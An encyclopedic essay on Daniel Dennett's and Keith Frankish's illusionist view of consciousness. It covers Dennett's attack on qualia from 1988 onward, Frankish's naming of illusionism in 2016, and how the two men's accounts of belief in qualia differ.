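# Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett on consciousness as an illusion

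## Dennett's view before it was called illusionism, 1988 to 2011

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher and cognitive scientist who taught for most of his career at Tufts University. Keith Frankish is a British philosopher of mind. Both accept that people see colours, taste coffee and suffer pain, but they deny that these experiences have a felt quality over and above everything the brain does in having them, one that only the person concerned can inspect. Most people would never think of doubting that such a quality exists. Frankish named this position "illusionism" in 2016, and Dennett accepted the name, but Dennett had been defending the view since the late 1970s.

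Philosophers use the term *phenomenal consciousness* for having experiences with such a feel. The feels themselves are called *qualia* (singular *quale*) or *phenomenal properties*. Examples are the redness of a tomato as it looks to someone and the sting of a burn. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish 2016) describes them as qualities that people supposedly find by introspection and that determine what it is like to have an experience. Frankish uses "experience" for the states that the senses produce, whatever their nature, so one can deny qualia without denying experiences. *Phenomenal realism* is the view that experiences really have phenomenal properties. Realists face what David Chalmers named the *hard problem* of explaining why and how physical processes give rise to phenomenal consciousness. It seems one could explain how a brain sorts wavelengths, stores memories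 and produces speech without explaining why any of this feels like anything. Denying qualia avoids the hard problem, but one must then explain why nearly everyone believes in them.

### The attack on qualia

In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett denies that qualia exist as philosophers have traditionally conceived them. The title's verb comes from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, where to "quine", after W. V. Quine, is to deny resolutely that something real exists. According to Dennett, the tradition gives qualia four properties. They are ineffable, since nobody can convey in words exactly how coffee tastes. They are intrinsic, meaning that a quale is what it is regardless of its relations to anything else, including how the taster reacts to it. They are private, so no outside test could compare one person's with another's. And the person who has them apprehends them directly. Dennett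 grants that experiences have properties, and that some of these make coffee taste different from tea, but he claims that none of them is special in any of these four ways.

Dennett uses fifteen "intuition pumps", thought experiments meant to weaken our confidence in what seems obvious. The best known concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the flavour of Maxwell House constant. After six years, neither likes the coffee any more. Chase says that it tastes the same as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards have not changed, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the machinery behind them, so the coffee no longer tastes to him as it used to.

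If there are qualia, the two men describe different changes. Chase says his quale is the same but his reaction to it has changed, while Sanborn says his quale has changed but his standards have not. Either man could be wrong. Chase's qualia may have drifted too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may be misremembering the old taste, as people misremember the size of the desks in a childhood classroom. Introspection cannot settle this, because each man has only a present taste and a memory to compare, and the reliability of the memory is part of what is in doubt. Outside tests do better. If Chase cannot re-identify a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after the first sip, his confidence about a taste from six years ago looks foolish.

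Dennett uses a further case to show that outside tests also have limits. Surgeons cross Chase's taste connections so that sugar tastes salty, and over time he adapts until he behaves and talks just as he did before. Suppose physiologists find that he recovered because of an adjustment in how he consults his memory. One can say that his qualia are still abnormal and his memories have shifted to match them, or equally that the comparison with memory happens before the qualia arise, so he has his old qualia back. No physiological finding will settle which side of memory the qualia belong on, and Chase cannot settle it either. So his access to his own qualia is no more direct than his access to the temperature of the room, and in this case it is rather worse.

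Chase might stop separating the coffee's taste from his reaction to it. His wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. Experienced beer drinkers similarly insist that beer no longer tastes to them as it did at the first sip, or they would never have kept drinking it. This is sensible, but it makes the taste depend partly on the taster's reactions, and a property that depends on reactions is relational, not intrinsic. Chase therefore has to give up either the claim that his qualia are intrinsic or the claim that he grasps them directly. Dennett argues that the everyday notion of "that taste" never specified whether it meant the intrinsic property or the one grasped directly.

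A realist may reply that the story shows only that memory is fallible, and that Chase still knows perfectly well how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett anticipates this reply and asks what follows from that knowledge. If nothing does, not even a way to distinguish Chase's predicament from Sanborn's, he sees no point in claiming to have it. This is the weakest step in the paper's argument, since a realist need not accept that a fact must have detectable consequences, and Dennett himself describes the result as an intensified version of the "verificationist" case against qualia. Another realist may simply drop the four marks and keep the word "qualia". Dennett's answer to this is openly tactical. A biologist could go on using "élan vital", the old name for a supposed life force, as a name for DNA, but it would be foolish given what else the term suggests. Dennett thinks it better to say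 that there are no qualia at all, and he classes his position as a form of eliminative materialism, which drops a confused notion instead of matching it to something physical.

The paper also begins to explain why qualia seem to exist. The sound of a guitar's open low string may seem simple and indescribable. But if the string is plucked again while touched lightly at the octave, so that only the high harmonic sounds, and then plucked open once more, the listener can hear the harmonic within the note. The listener's ear was already responding to the overtones the first time, since they make the note sound like a guitar and not a harpsichord, but the listener couldn't pick them out. On Dennett's account, the simplicity that people ascribe to qualia reflects a similar limit on their ability to analyze their own responses, and training can shift that limit. He explains ineffability by comparison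 with an old spies' trick of tearing a Jello box in two so that two people can identify each other by matching the halves. The torn edge is too intricate to describe in practice, though not in principle, and a person whose sense organ responded to something equally intricate would find it just as hard to describe.

### A neutral method

People say that they have mental images, pains and vivid colours, and a science of consciousness has to deal with these reports. Dennett proposed *heterophenomenology* (the phenomenology of someone other than oneself), a procedure for using the reports as data without first deciding whether they are true. *Consciousness Explained* (1991) sets it out in stages.

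1. The experimenter records everything the subject says and does, and has the speech transcribed.
2. The experimenter interprets the transcript as a series of assertions, questions and comments by someone who means them. A button-press counts as an assertion too, if the instructions gave it a meaning.
3. From these the experimenter compiles the subject's "heterophenomenological world", a description of how things seem to that person.
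4. The experimenter stays neutral on whether anything answers to the description, and looks for what causes the subject to believe and say these things.

The third stage is modelled on reading fiction. Readers agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without needing a view about whether he existed. Questions the stories don't settle have no answer. The same is true of a subject's world, because only the report determines what is in it.

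Dennett illustrates the neutrality with an invented tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. Visiting anthropologists can convert, or they can study the religion as agnostics. The agnostics collect descriptions, ask about discrepancies, such as whether Feenoman's eyes are blue or brown, and end with a full account of the god as the tribe believes him to be. The believers have complete authority on what they believe, but whether Feenoman exists is a separate question. If the anthropologists find a blue-eyed man who heals the sick and swings through the trees, they might conclude that he was behind most of the stories, although he cannot fly. If they find nobody who fits at all well, they will conclude that the tribe was sincere but mistaken. Dennett wants to leave the same choice open for consciousness. If brain events have enough of the features that people ascribe to their mental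 images, then people were talking about those events all along. If the resemblance is slight, people were wrong about what was going on inside them.

This kind of neutrality can end up supporting what subjects report. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, cites experiments in which Roger Shepard and colleagues showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether both depicted the same object from different angles. Most people said they rotated one figure in their mind's eye. The researchers tested this by timing the answers, which took longer in direct proportion to the angle, as if people were rotating an image at about 60 degrees a second. This supported the reports, but psychologists continued to argue about what process produced the timings.

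Joseph Levine, a philosopher who defends qualia, objected that the data for a theory of consciousness are experiences themselves, not beliefs about them. Dennett replied that any experiences people don't believe they have are as hidden from them as from the experimenter, and that if people believe they have experiences they don't have, the belief is what needs explaining. Chalmers held that scientists do and should treat reports as a fallible guide to experience, believing them unless there is reason not to. Dennett challenged him to name an experiment that this policy would allow and heterophenomenology would forbid. Chalmers conceded that both could accommodate the same experiments, but said they differed in how to interpret the results.

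Dennett's readers often confuse heterophenomenology with his denial of qualia, and that concession helps to separate them. Heterophenomenology is a method, and it does not entail that qualia are unreal, any more than agnostic anthropology entails that there are no gods. Dennett calls it the beginning of a science of consciousness and not the end, and he distinguishes it from his own "deflationary" theory, which is one of many that it permits. A dualist could compile the same transcripts. The denial of qualia is a claim about what exists, and it has to rest on the arguments of 1988 and on an account of how a brain could come to believe in qualia if there were none. Still, the method is not entirely neutral. It treats beliefs as the thing to be explained, so a theory that accounts for all of them can claim to be complete, while a realist in Levine's position thinks that such a theory could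 still leave out the main thing that needs explaining.

### The user illusion and its missing user

Dennett gives his positive account in the rest of *Consciousness Explained*. In his summary of the book, *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) says outright that the idea of phenomenal properties, in addition to the informational and functional ones his theory covers, is an illusion produced by bad theorizing.

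Dennett borrows a comparison from computing. A person using a word processor seems to move a cursor to the place where a file is kept, open the file and unroll it like a scroll. Nothing in the machine looks like a scroll, and the user doesn't know or care how the circuits work. Programmers call this helpful but false appearance the *user illusion*. Dennett suggests that people relate to their own brains much as users relate to their computers. The brain does many things in parallel. On top of this activity, training, language and culture install something like a program that handles one topic after another, and this is the stream of consciousness. When people introspect, they learn about themselves in the program's terms, which are useful for self-control but reveal almost nothing about neurons.

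The comparison with a computer screen raises a problem, because a screen has a user in front of it, and it is unclear who would be deceived by an illusion in the mind. Putting a small spectator inside the head would restore the picture that Dennett calls the Cartesian Theater and spends much of the book attacking. It would also explain nothing, since the spectator's own consciousness would need explaining in turn. Dennett therefore limits the comparison and says that the brain has no inner screen and no inner viewer. Instead, it has many unconscious subsystems with restricted access to one another, and these restrictions shape what the whole person can report and believe.

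Dennett uses Shakey, a robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, to show how a system can have the benefits of a picture without containing one. Shakey used a television camera to tell boxes from pyramids. Observers could watch a monitor on which a grainy image turned into a line drawing, whose corners the program then classified. The robot did not use the monitor and would have sorted boxes just as well with it unplugged, because its program operated on strings of zeros and ones. Dennett then imagines a Shakey that can talk and that explains, when asked, that it draws white lines around the shapes in its mind's eye. That report would be a fair metaphor for the processing, even though the robot contains no white lines and has no mind's eye.

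He presses the point with zombies, imagined beings that function exactly like humans but lack phenomenal consciousness. Such a being would have to monitor its own inner states, and monitor that monitoring, to converse about them. Dennett calls such a zombie a "zimbo" and observes that it would believe itself to be conscious. It would be subject to a user illusion despite having no phenomenal consciousness. Dennett means the parable ironically, since he thinks the notion of a zombie is incoherent, but it raises a problem for realists about qualia. A zimbo would say everything a person says in favour of qualia, and for the same mechanical causes. The realist must answer that people have the feel itself as well as the belief, which is the claim in dispute.

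In his 2002 lecture *Explaining the "Magic" of Consciousness*, Dennett compares consciousness to stage magic. He recalls seeing Bellotto's view of Dresden from across a museum gallery. The bridge appeared to be full of people in detailed costume, but when he walked up to it he saw only blobs of paint. He doubts that his brain had painted in the hats and coats for him to look at. He thinks it had formed an expectation of finding them, and that this expectation was all the "filling in" there was. The same idea underlies his denial of "real seemings", inner appearances over and above people's judgments. Likewise, a magician doesn't need to saw anyone in half if the audience comes to believe it happened. Dennett suspects that the hard problem arises in the same way, when people mistake a large collection of explicable tricks for one inexplicable effect. He admits that he cannot prove this, but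 adds that Chalmers cannot prove the contrary and that an appeal to intuition is a poor foundation for a science.

### Change blindness

Readers can distrust the example of Chase and Sanborn because it is fictional. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), Dennett makes a similar argument using *change blindness*, which readers can experience for themselves. It is the failure to notice a large change in a scene when a brief interruption covers the moment of change. In a typical demonstration, two photographs alternate on a screen with a short blank between them. They are identical except for the colour of one sizeable area. Viewers commonly stare for many seconds before they see the difference, and afterwards cannot understand how they missed it. Dennett asks them whether their colour qualia for that area were changing before they noticed.

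The viewer might answer yes, because the light reaching the eye was changing and so was the early visual system's response. In that case, the viewer's qualia were repeatedly changing back and forth without the viewer noticing, and the experimenter, who knew which picture was on the screen, knew more about them than the viewer did. That is hard to reconcile with the doctrine that people apprehend their qualia directly.

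If the answer is no, the qualia stayed the same until the viewer noticed the change. This preserves the viewer's authority but makes qualia depend on noticing. The viewer's judgment then settles what a quale is, as a novelist settles the colour of a character's hair, and the quale is no longer an intrinsic property that the judgment is about. The worse problem for the realist is that a zombie makes all the same judgments. If judging is enough for qualia, zombies have them too, and qualia can no longer be what zombies are supposed to lack.

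Many people would rather say that they do not know. Some will find that they no longer know what they meant by "qualia", which is the result Dennett wanted. Others will insist that the word is clear and that they merely cannot tell whether their qualia changed. In that case they have no privileged access to their qualia. Either outside investigation can settle the question, which makes qualia a topic for ordinary third-person science, or nothing can settle it, and it is hard to see what qualia add to any account of the mind.

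The first answer probably requires the smallest concession from a realist, who keeps qualia but gives up the idea that we notice everything about them. To notice a change, a person has to compare what they see now with what they saw a moment ago, and they could have two different experiences in succession without making the comparison. Frankish concludes from such cases that people can be under a kind of illusion about their own phenomenal consciousness, because they overestimate how detailed and stable their visual experience is. He does not think this amounts to illusionism, since the mistake concerns the extent of experience and not its nature.

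## Frankish names the view and Dennett accepts the name, 2012 to 2019

Dennett's 1988 attack left physicalists a way to keep qualia. Physicalists hold that everything, including the mind, is physical. Many of them agreed that no property of experience is private, intrinsic or beyond description, but said that experiences still have a feel, which a theory of consciousness ought to explain. Dennett had answered this with little more than his remark about "élan vital". Frankish answered it at greater length in *Quining Diet Qualia* (2012), whose title borrows Dennett's verb.

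### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Frankish named three notions of qualia after soft drinks. *Classic qualia* are the full-strength version that Dennett attacked. *Diet qualia*, which many physicalists believe in, have a real feel but lack the features that make classic qualia hard to fit into a physical world. *Zero qualia* are whatever features of an experience make people judge that it has classic qualia, and they involve no feel. Suppose a woman looks at a tomato and says that it gives her an inner redness she could never convey to anyone. Whatever in her visual system causes her to say so is a zero quale. Everyone can accept that it exists, including people who think there is no inner redness.

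Frankish argues that the diet version has no content of its own. A physicalist who takes away privacy, intrinsicality and ineffability has to say what makes the remaining property a feel. Answering that the property is "what it is like" to see red doesn't help. If the phrase refers to a felt quality, the physicalist has returned to the classic notion, and if it means only that the brain represents its own state to itself, zero qualia are enough.

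Frankish finds the same mistake in actual theories. According to higher-order perception theory, an experience becomes conscious when the brain perceives its own sensory states through a kind of inner sense. He grants that such monitoring might well give people the impression that their experiences have an intrinsic quality, but explaining that impression does not explain the quality itself.

Many physicalists reply that the problem comes from how people think about their experiences. According to this reply, known as the phenomenal concept strategy, a person picks out a pain simply by recognising it ("that again"), and nothing in this way of thinking connects the pain with neurons. Pain therefore seems non-physical even though it is a state of the brain. Frankish asks what the person recognises. If it is just something that may or may not have a qualitative feel, nobody should have found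 it hard to believe that it was physical. If it is a feel, the physicalist still has to explain how a feel can be physical, or admit that the concept misrepresents the brain state as having a feel.

Some physicalists, following Joseph Levine, accept that qualia are real and that an "explanatory gap" separates them from the brain. Frankish concedes that his argument does not work against those who are content to leave the gap open. He says only that others may prefer to treat qualia as an illusion they can explain, rather than as real but inexplicable.

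### A conference off Greenland

In June 2014 the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, under Dmitry Volkov, held a conference on a sailing boat off Greenland. Frankish presented an early version of the article that gave illusionism its name, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz commented on it. Dennett and Patricia Churchland, another philosopher who looks to neuroscience to explain the mind, were also on board. In a blog post about the trip, *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?*, Philip Goff describes an illusionist majority facing an official opposition of three. They were David Chalmers, Martine Nida-Rümelin, who believes in immaterial minds, and Goff himself, a panpsychist who holds that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter.

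Goff agreed with Frankish on a good deal, including that no conventional neuroscientific theory would explain why the brain has an inner life. Goff inferred that science needs to go beyond such theories, while Frankish inferred that there is no inner life of that sort to explain. Goff called illusionism the most implausible position any philosopher had come up with, and said he was more certain of the pain in his knee than of the external world. He did accept that people sometimes misjudge their experiences, for instance by mistaking pressure for pain. He called the view incoherent mainly because he takes thoughts to be conscious experiences, so that anyone who falsely believed they were conscious would be conscious in believing it. He admitted that this theory of thought is highly contentious. An illusionist has to reject it and explain false beliefs about experience without appealing to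 how anything feels.

In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* (2015), Dennett complained that readers still dismissed his theory as "the swiftly self-refuting claim that consciousness is an illusion". He named the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Prinz as allies whose theories shared important features with his. He had considered restating his theory to show where they all agreed and disagreed, but decided against it because life was short. Frankish did much of this comparison in his article the following year.

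### The name and the position

The article opens with a joke by James Randi, a magician who exposed fraudulent psychics. Randi said that if Uri Geller was performing his feats by divine means, he was doing it the hard way. Frankish then asks how scientists should respond to a report of psychokinesis, the power to move objects by thought alone. They could accept the power as real and revise physics to account for it. They could accept it and argue that a known force, such as electromagnetism, causes it. Or they could deny that anyone has the power and investigate how the performers create the appearance of it.

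Theories of consciousness divide in the same way. *Radical realism* holds that phenomenal consciousness is real and that explaining it requires a major addition to science, such as immaterial minds or new physics. *Conservative realism*, the position of most physicalists, holds that it is real and that ordinary cognitive science can explain it. Supporters of *illusionism* agree with radical realists that phenomenal consciousness would not fit into existing science, and with conservative realists that science needs no major addition. They can accept both claims because they deny that experiences have phenomenal properties.

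Philosophers already had names for such a denial. In 1988 Dennett had classed his own view as a form of eliminative materialism. Frankish found "eliminativism" misleading because it suggests that belief in qualia is merely a theoretical mistake, that anyone who gives up the belief must also give up much of everyday psychology, and that talk of qualia has no use. Illusionists need not accept any of this. He also rejected "irrealism", since an illusion is itself real and can have considerable power over people.

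He illustrates the use of such talk with a theatregoer, Lucy, who says that Lear's anguish in the final scenes was heartbreaking. She means the anguish of a fictional king. No one on the stage was in anguish, and the actor's words and gestures were not heartbreaking in themselves. She is right to talk this way, because responding to the king's anguish is the point of watching the play. Frankish thinks people can go on talking about the feel of their experiences in the same way, although scientists might do better to avoid the term. He recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because Lucy knows that she is at a play and most people do not regard their qualia as fictional.

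*Sceptical Alternatives*, a 2018 paper defending a "modest realism" about experience, finds Frankish's analysis helpful but his account of how illusionism relates to eliminative materialism confused.

Frankish then distinguishes two kinds of illusionism. *Weak illusionism* is the view that phenomenal properties are real but that introspection misrepresents them as private, ineffable and so on. In his 2012 terms, it is a belief in diet qualia. *Strong illusionism* is the view that there are no phenomenal properties, and this is what Frankish means by "illusionism" when he uses the word alone.

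Frankish marks the difference with the term *quasi-phenomenal property*, a new name for the zero quale. This is a non-qualitative physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Humphrey's example of the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions, helps explain the idea. The psychologist Richard Gregory built a wooden object, which Humphrey calls the "Gregundrum", that looks exactly like a solid Penrose triangle, but only from one angle. An object can therefore have the property of looking like a Penrose triangle from the right position, although no object can be one. On Frankish's account, introspection is limited to the one angle from which the brain's activity looks like a quale.

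This leaves the *illusion problem*, which is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and why the impression is so strong. Frankish says the inner representations that produce the illusion must not have a feel of their own, or the theory would explain unreal qualia by means of real ones. Their content has to come from their role in the brain, such as what triggers them and what thoughts and reactions they cause.

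He sketches how this might work. People may have a general idea of a simple, inner, directly known quality, which they could have inherited or picked up from their culture. They can also recognise particular sensory states when these recur. Together, these abilities would produce the thought of "this kind of phenomenal property", although the state they recognise is a complicated physical one. Frankish compares this to a believer at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm" while pointing at something else. The sketch explains how someone could think about a quale that doesn't exist. It does much less to explain why the thought should be as vivid as a toothache, and Frankish presents it only as one line of research among several.

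### The arguments for an illusion

One of Frankish's arguments comes from Chalmers, who acknowledges its force but does not accept its conclusion. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without supposing that UFOs exist, their belief is no evidence that UFOs exist. Many opponents of physicalism accept that physical causes can explain everything people say about their experience. By the same reasoning, what people say is no evidence for non-physical qualia. A physicalist who believes in qualia can avoid this argument by saying that qualia are physical and are among the causes of what people say.

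Frankish's other argument is meant to catch the physicalist as well. It runs as follows.

1. If a property resists physical explanation, or can be detected only from one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory.
2. Phenomenal properties resist physical explanation, and only the person who has them seems able to detect them.
3. People could be mistaken about having them.
4. Phenomenal properties are therefore probably illusory.

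Frankish uses the realists' own evidence against them. Realists point out that nobody can explain why brain activity should feel like anything, and that zombies seem possible to imagine. They conclude that qualia are something extra. Frankish answers that an illusion would produce the same difficulties without adding anything to physics.

Frankish defends the third step by considering how a quale could matter to anyone. A person can remember, report or care about a property only if the mind represents it. He imagines a creature that has real phenomenal properties but no representations of them. It could form no beliefs about its qualia and would never react to them, so they would make no difference to its mental life. But representations can be wrong, and introspection provides no independent way to check them. When scientists inspect the brain from outside, they find nothing that resembles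 the qualities people describe.

Frankish says that even a remote possibility that people are in error strongly supports the conclusion that they are. That goes too far as it stands. An unlikely explanation is the best one only if its rivals are even less likely, so the argument depends on how improbable one already finds immaterial minds, panpsychism and a successful physicalist account of qualia. Someone who shares Frankish's low opinion of all three has good reason to agree with him. Goff, who thinks panpsychism fairly plausible and illusionism barely thinkable, could accept the first two steps as a rule of thumb and still reject the conclusion. The case also differs from psychokinesis, because an investigator can search the performer's sleeves but nobody has an independent way to look for a quale. A believer in private qualities would expect an outside search to find nothing.

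A realist can also reject the third step. Chalmers holds that people are *directly acquainted* with their phenomenal properties. Having such a property means standing in a relation of knowledge to it, with no process in between that could go wrong. Frankish replies that this certainty would not help the realist, because thinking or saying "I am certain that I have qualia" involves a representation, which can be mistaken like any other. This is a serious difficulty for the realist, whose case has to consist of thoughts and statements.

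Illusionists have their own difficulty with causation. Pain drives people to act, but a property that doesn't exist cannot make anyone act. In his article, Frankish answers that qualia have power as fictional characters do, by being thought about. The philosopher Georges Rey objected that only the thoughts have effects, not their non-existent objects. In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to commentators, Frankish (2016) agreed and called his own wording loose.

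### Dennett takes the name

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Frankish's article in a special issue with nearly twenty responses, according to Blackmore (2016), who contributed *Delusions of consciousness*. In his response, *Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness*, Dennett begins with the everyday meaning of "illusionist", an expert in sleight of hand, and applies it to himself and Frankish: "We philosophical illusionists are also illusionists in the everyday sense — or should be." He says their job is to work out how the "magic" is done.

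Dennett reuses the comparison with stage magic from his 2002 lecture in the commentary to argue about where research should start. Richard Carrier, discussing the commentary on his blog, repeats its example of a magician who seems to saw a woman in half. A sensible spectator looks for the trick before proposing that people can survive being cut in two. Dennett likewise wants researchers to thoroughly explore the possibility that consciousness is an illusion before they turn to exotic theories, especially since those theories make few testable predictions.

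If illusionism is the default, realists have to give a reason for going beyond it, though it could still be false. Their obvious reason is that illusionism denies the very thing a theory of consciousness should explain, and so cannot be the default explanation. Frankish replies that this objection begs the question. He says a theory should explain whatever people refer to as "conscious experience", and the two sides disagree about whether that involves real qualia or the illusion of them. Unlike the diet qualia he had rejected in 2012, this starting point does not assume that there is any feel to explain.

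The reply answers the charge that Dennett's proposal is circular, but it does not show that the proposal succeeds. Frankish admits that illusionists can so far offer only vague sketches of how the brain produces the illusion. He says he put the case less forcefully than Dennett for purely tactical reasons, and he accepts Dennett's warning against listing the theoretical options before doing the detailed empirical work.

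In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that physicalists cannot keep phenomenal consciousness and that middle positions fail. But he endorses illusionism while rejecting physicalism, because he thinks combining the two undermines the evidence from which people built their picture of the physical world. Frankish accepts that the two doctrines can be separated but denies that combining them undermines the evidence. He argues that someone can be right that there is a red postbox in the street and wrong that seeing it involves a reddish feel.

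Dennett kept the label. His 2019 contribution to a debate with Chalmers in the same journal is titled *Welcome to Strong Illusionism*. The title adopts Frankish's full term, "strong illusionism", and so identifies Dennett with the outright denial of qualia. He also kept using his older vocabulary. Tufts University's *Publications*, a list of his writings, includes a 2021 paper titled *The User-Illusion of Consciousness*.

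## Where the two differ in emphasis, 2016 to 2024

Dennett's "user illusion" covers more than Frankish's "illusion". Frankish's term refers to one mistake, the impression that experiences have phenomenal properties. Dennett came to apply his to almost everything people perceive, including the external world. Both men denied that qualia exist, and much of the difference between them is in tone. But they also differed in substance, because they explained the belief in qualia somewhat differently.

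### The user illusion after 2017

Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* follows the evolution of minds from the first living things to human culture, and again describes consciousness as an illusion. Scientific American's review of the book, *Is Consciousness Real?*, called this the oddest notion in the debate and likened such an illusion to Santa Claus. In a June 2019 interview with the philosopher Henry Shevlin, Dennett instead used the example of a smartphone, where his 1991 book had used a word processor (Shevlin, *Interview with Daniel Dennett*). A smartphone's apps are real and do what they appear to do, although the owner's picture of them is hugely simplified. Dennett called the owner the beneficiary of an illusion rather than its victim.

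He added that evolution has done the same job for "really all living organisms", especially those that move about, by simplifying the world for their benefit. His example is colours, which would not exist without colour vision. In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image* (Carroll 2020), he extended the term to the whole "manifest image", Wilfrid Sellars's name for the everyday world of colours, pains, dollars and home runs, as opposed to the particles and fields of physics. Dennett also told Carroll that starfish, trees and bacteria have "some of the aspects of consciousness". He did not claim in either remark that a bacterium has a picture of its own mind, which on his account begins in dealings with other people.

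When two people talk, neither can inspect the other's brain, so each forms a simplified model of the other as someone who sees, wants and believes things. The speaker often wants the listener to form this model. "Your consciousness is my user illusion of you," Dennett told Shevlin. People then model themselves in the same way, by asking themselves questions and noticing their answers. This would explain why a person's view of their own mind leaves out the workings of the brain, because they first used such models on others, whose brains they could not inspect.

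Language matters a great deal in Dennett's account, though he admitted to Carroll that he was "pretty much out on a limb" about it. He suspected that a zoo chimpanzee familiar with buckets and ropes could not idly imagine climbing a rope with a bucket over its head, because it had never learned to prompt itself with words, but he said he did not know. He was more confident that dogs, though conscious, have no hard problem, since they do not theorize about their consciousness.

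### "Then what happens?"

Dennett thought that most theories of consciousness stop halfway. Researchers follow a signal inwards from the eye until it "enters consciousness", then leave the rest to introspection. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) pressed a question he had first raised in 1991: once a content reaches consciousness, "then what happens?" He wanted to know what the content causes, enables or changes. He called this the *hard question* and argued that Chalmers's hard problem arises when people neglect this question.

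Part of Dennett's argument concerns *transduction*, the conversion of a signal from one medium to another. Cells in the eye convert light into electrical pulses. When someone plays a DVD, the equipment converts a signal back into coloured light for a viewer to see. The brain has no inner viewer, so it needs no second conversion, only information in a form that its other circuits can use, and there is nowhere for inner colours to appear. This is a good argument against an inner picture show, but it is less effective against a physicalist who thinks that the feel of red is some relational property of the pulses, since Dennett's conclusion covers only qualia "conceived of as intrinsic properties".

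Ned Block, a prominent defender of qualia, argues that experiences have "mental paint", properties of their own beyond those of the things they represent, and he allows that these may be relational properties of neurons. Dennett proposed *virtual* paint instead. His model is TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program, which puts "glue" between words and stretches it until each line fits the margins. The glue is a data structure, and Knuth had to specify exactly what the program would do with it. Dennett would accept mental paint if Block could likewise specify which processes in the brain use it and what they do as a result. Dennett conceded that he had only "a very promising hunch" about how neurons might implement such a thing.

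Frankish's illusion problem is one part of the hard question. Solving it requires explaining one group of effects, people's judgments that they have qualia. Dennett asked about every effect, and his general answer was "Almost anything can happen!" A thought of breakfast, for example, can lead to a memory, a joke or a plan. He complained that experiments hide this variety because researchers tell people to press one button for a tone and another for a click.

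Dennett and Frankish also worked on the hard question together. Dennett described to Carroll a thought experiment, then unpublished, about a drone that a human pilot steers by watching a screen. He and Frankish imagined moving all the pilot's decisions into the drone. The first step is to remove the screen, since the drone already has the information in a form it can compute with. They then imagined teaching the drone English so that people could make suggestions to it and it could make its own points.

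### Reactions, and a sketch of them

Frankish gave his own positive account of consciousness in an interview with Katarína Sklutová, *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (Frankish and Sklutová 2022). The first of its two layers is *perceptual consciousness*. The senses send signals to the brain, which picks out patterns worth recognising. When a person attends to something, the brain broadcasts the information to the systems for belief, emotion, memory, planning and language. These respond with expectations, associations and feelings, which Frankish understands as functional states. He regards this pattern of reactions as the core of consciousness and thinks it involves no illusion. He also places the badness of pain in this layer.

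The second layer is *introspective consciousness*, a capacity to monitor those reactions. It would help social creatures to tell one another how things had affected them and to plan for good experiences. A rough model is enough for these purposes. It lets people recognise an experience, compare it with others and say whether it is pleasant, but it doesn't reveal that the experience is a pattern of reactions. They therefore take it for a simple quality that they know directly. The brain combines this model with sensory information, so the quality seems to belong to the object. Frankish concludes that such qualities "are not really anywhere".

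Frankish's account differs from the usual higher-order theories, which hold that the brain represents its own perceptual states. In his version, the brain represents its reactions to those states. He calls his description of the first layer "very crude". The second layer is a model that leaves out detail, which explains why people cannot say more about their experiences. The obvious gap is that this doesn't yet explain why they become convinced that they have found a special quality, rather than concluding that they lack information. Frankish's best answer is that the model represents how strongly things affect a person, which gives the supposed quality its force.

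### A red postbox

Suppose a woman with a letter in her bag sees a red postbox. Light from the paint reaches her eyes, her visual system classifies it, and nothing in her brain turns red. She remembers the letter and crosses the road. Dennett and Frankish would both accept this account and agree that she is right to call the postbox red.

On Frankish's account, her experience is the whole set of reactions, including her memory of the letter and her readiness to say "red". Her introspective system detects the overall pattern of these reactions, so she can tell that it is more like her reaction to orange than her reaction to blue. Because she can't detect the individual reactions, she believes that she is aware of one indescribable quality.

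In *Consciousness is not what it seems*, Frankish (2025) adopts Dennett's description of consciousness as "fame in the brain". He also explains why others accept a person's word that a postbox seems red to her. Her inclination to say so is one of the reactions that make up the experience. He compares this to a fire alarm that goes off by playing a recording of someone shouting that the alarm is going off, so the recording cannot be wrong.

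Dennett would begin by asking the woman how she knows she is seeing a postbox. (He put the same question to himself about a birdhouse when talking to Carroll.) She can answer that her eyes are open and that it looks like one, but she can say nothing more, because she has no access to the processing between her eyes and her speech. In his 2018 paper, Dennett uses an idea from a correspondent, Richard Power, to explain how she might fill this gap. A visitor to the Louvre can examine both the oil paint of the *Mona Lisa* and the woman it depicts. The woman in the street has access only to what her perceptions depict, a red postbox, and not to their medium. If she assumes there must be a medium and models it on paint, she will give it the postbox's colour and so arrive at a red quale.

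Frankish and Dennett differ on why someone who sees red believes in inner redness. Frankish thinks a monitoring system gives her a distorted view of something inside her, and that she will still be inclined to believe in inner redness after his arguments have convinced her that there is none. In Dennett's 2018 version, she has no view of the brain's medium of representation, distorted or otherwise. Her belief in qualia is "a theorist's illusion" that comes from bad theory rather than observation, so one might expect a better theory to remove it.

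Both men qualified their positions in ways that reduce the difference between them. Frankish said that people are strongly inclined to believe in qualia only "given suitable theoretical priming". In 2016 he had conceded to the philosopher Pete Mandik that introspection alone does not lead people to find their experiences mysterious, and that they first have to consider questions such as where the colour of an after-image is or what science says about colour. Dennett thought that evolution and culture had given people a simplified view of their own minds. The remaining difference can be investigated. If people who had never met these puzzles readily described private inner qualities, that would favour Frankish's monitoring system.

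### Two senses of "illusion"

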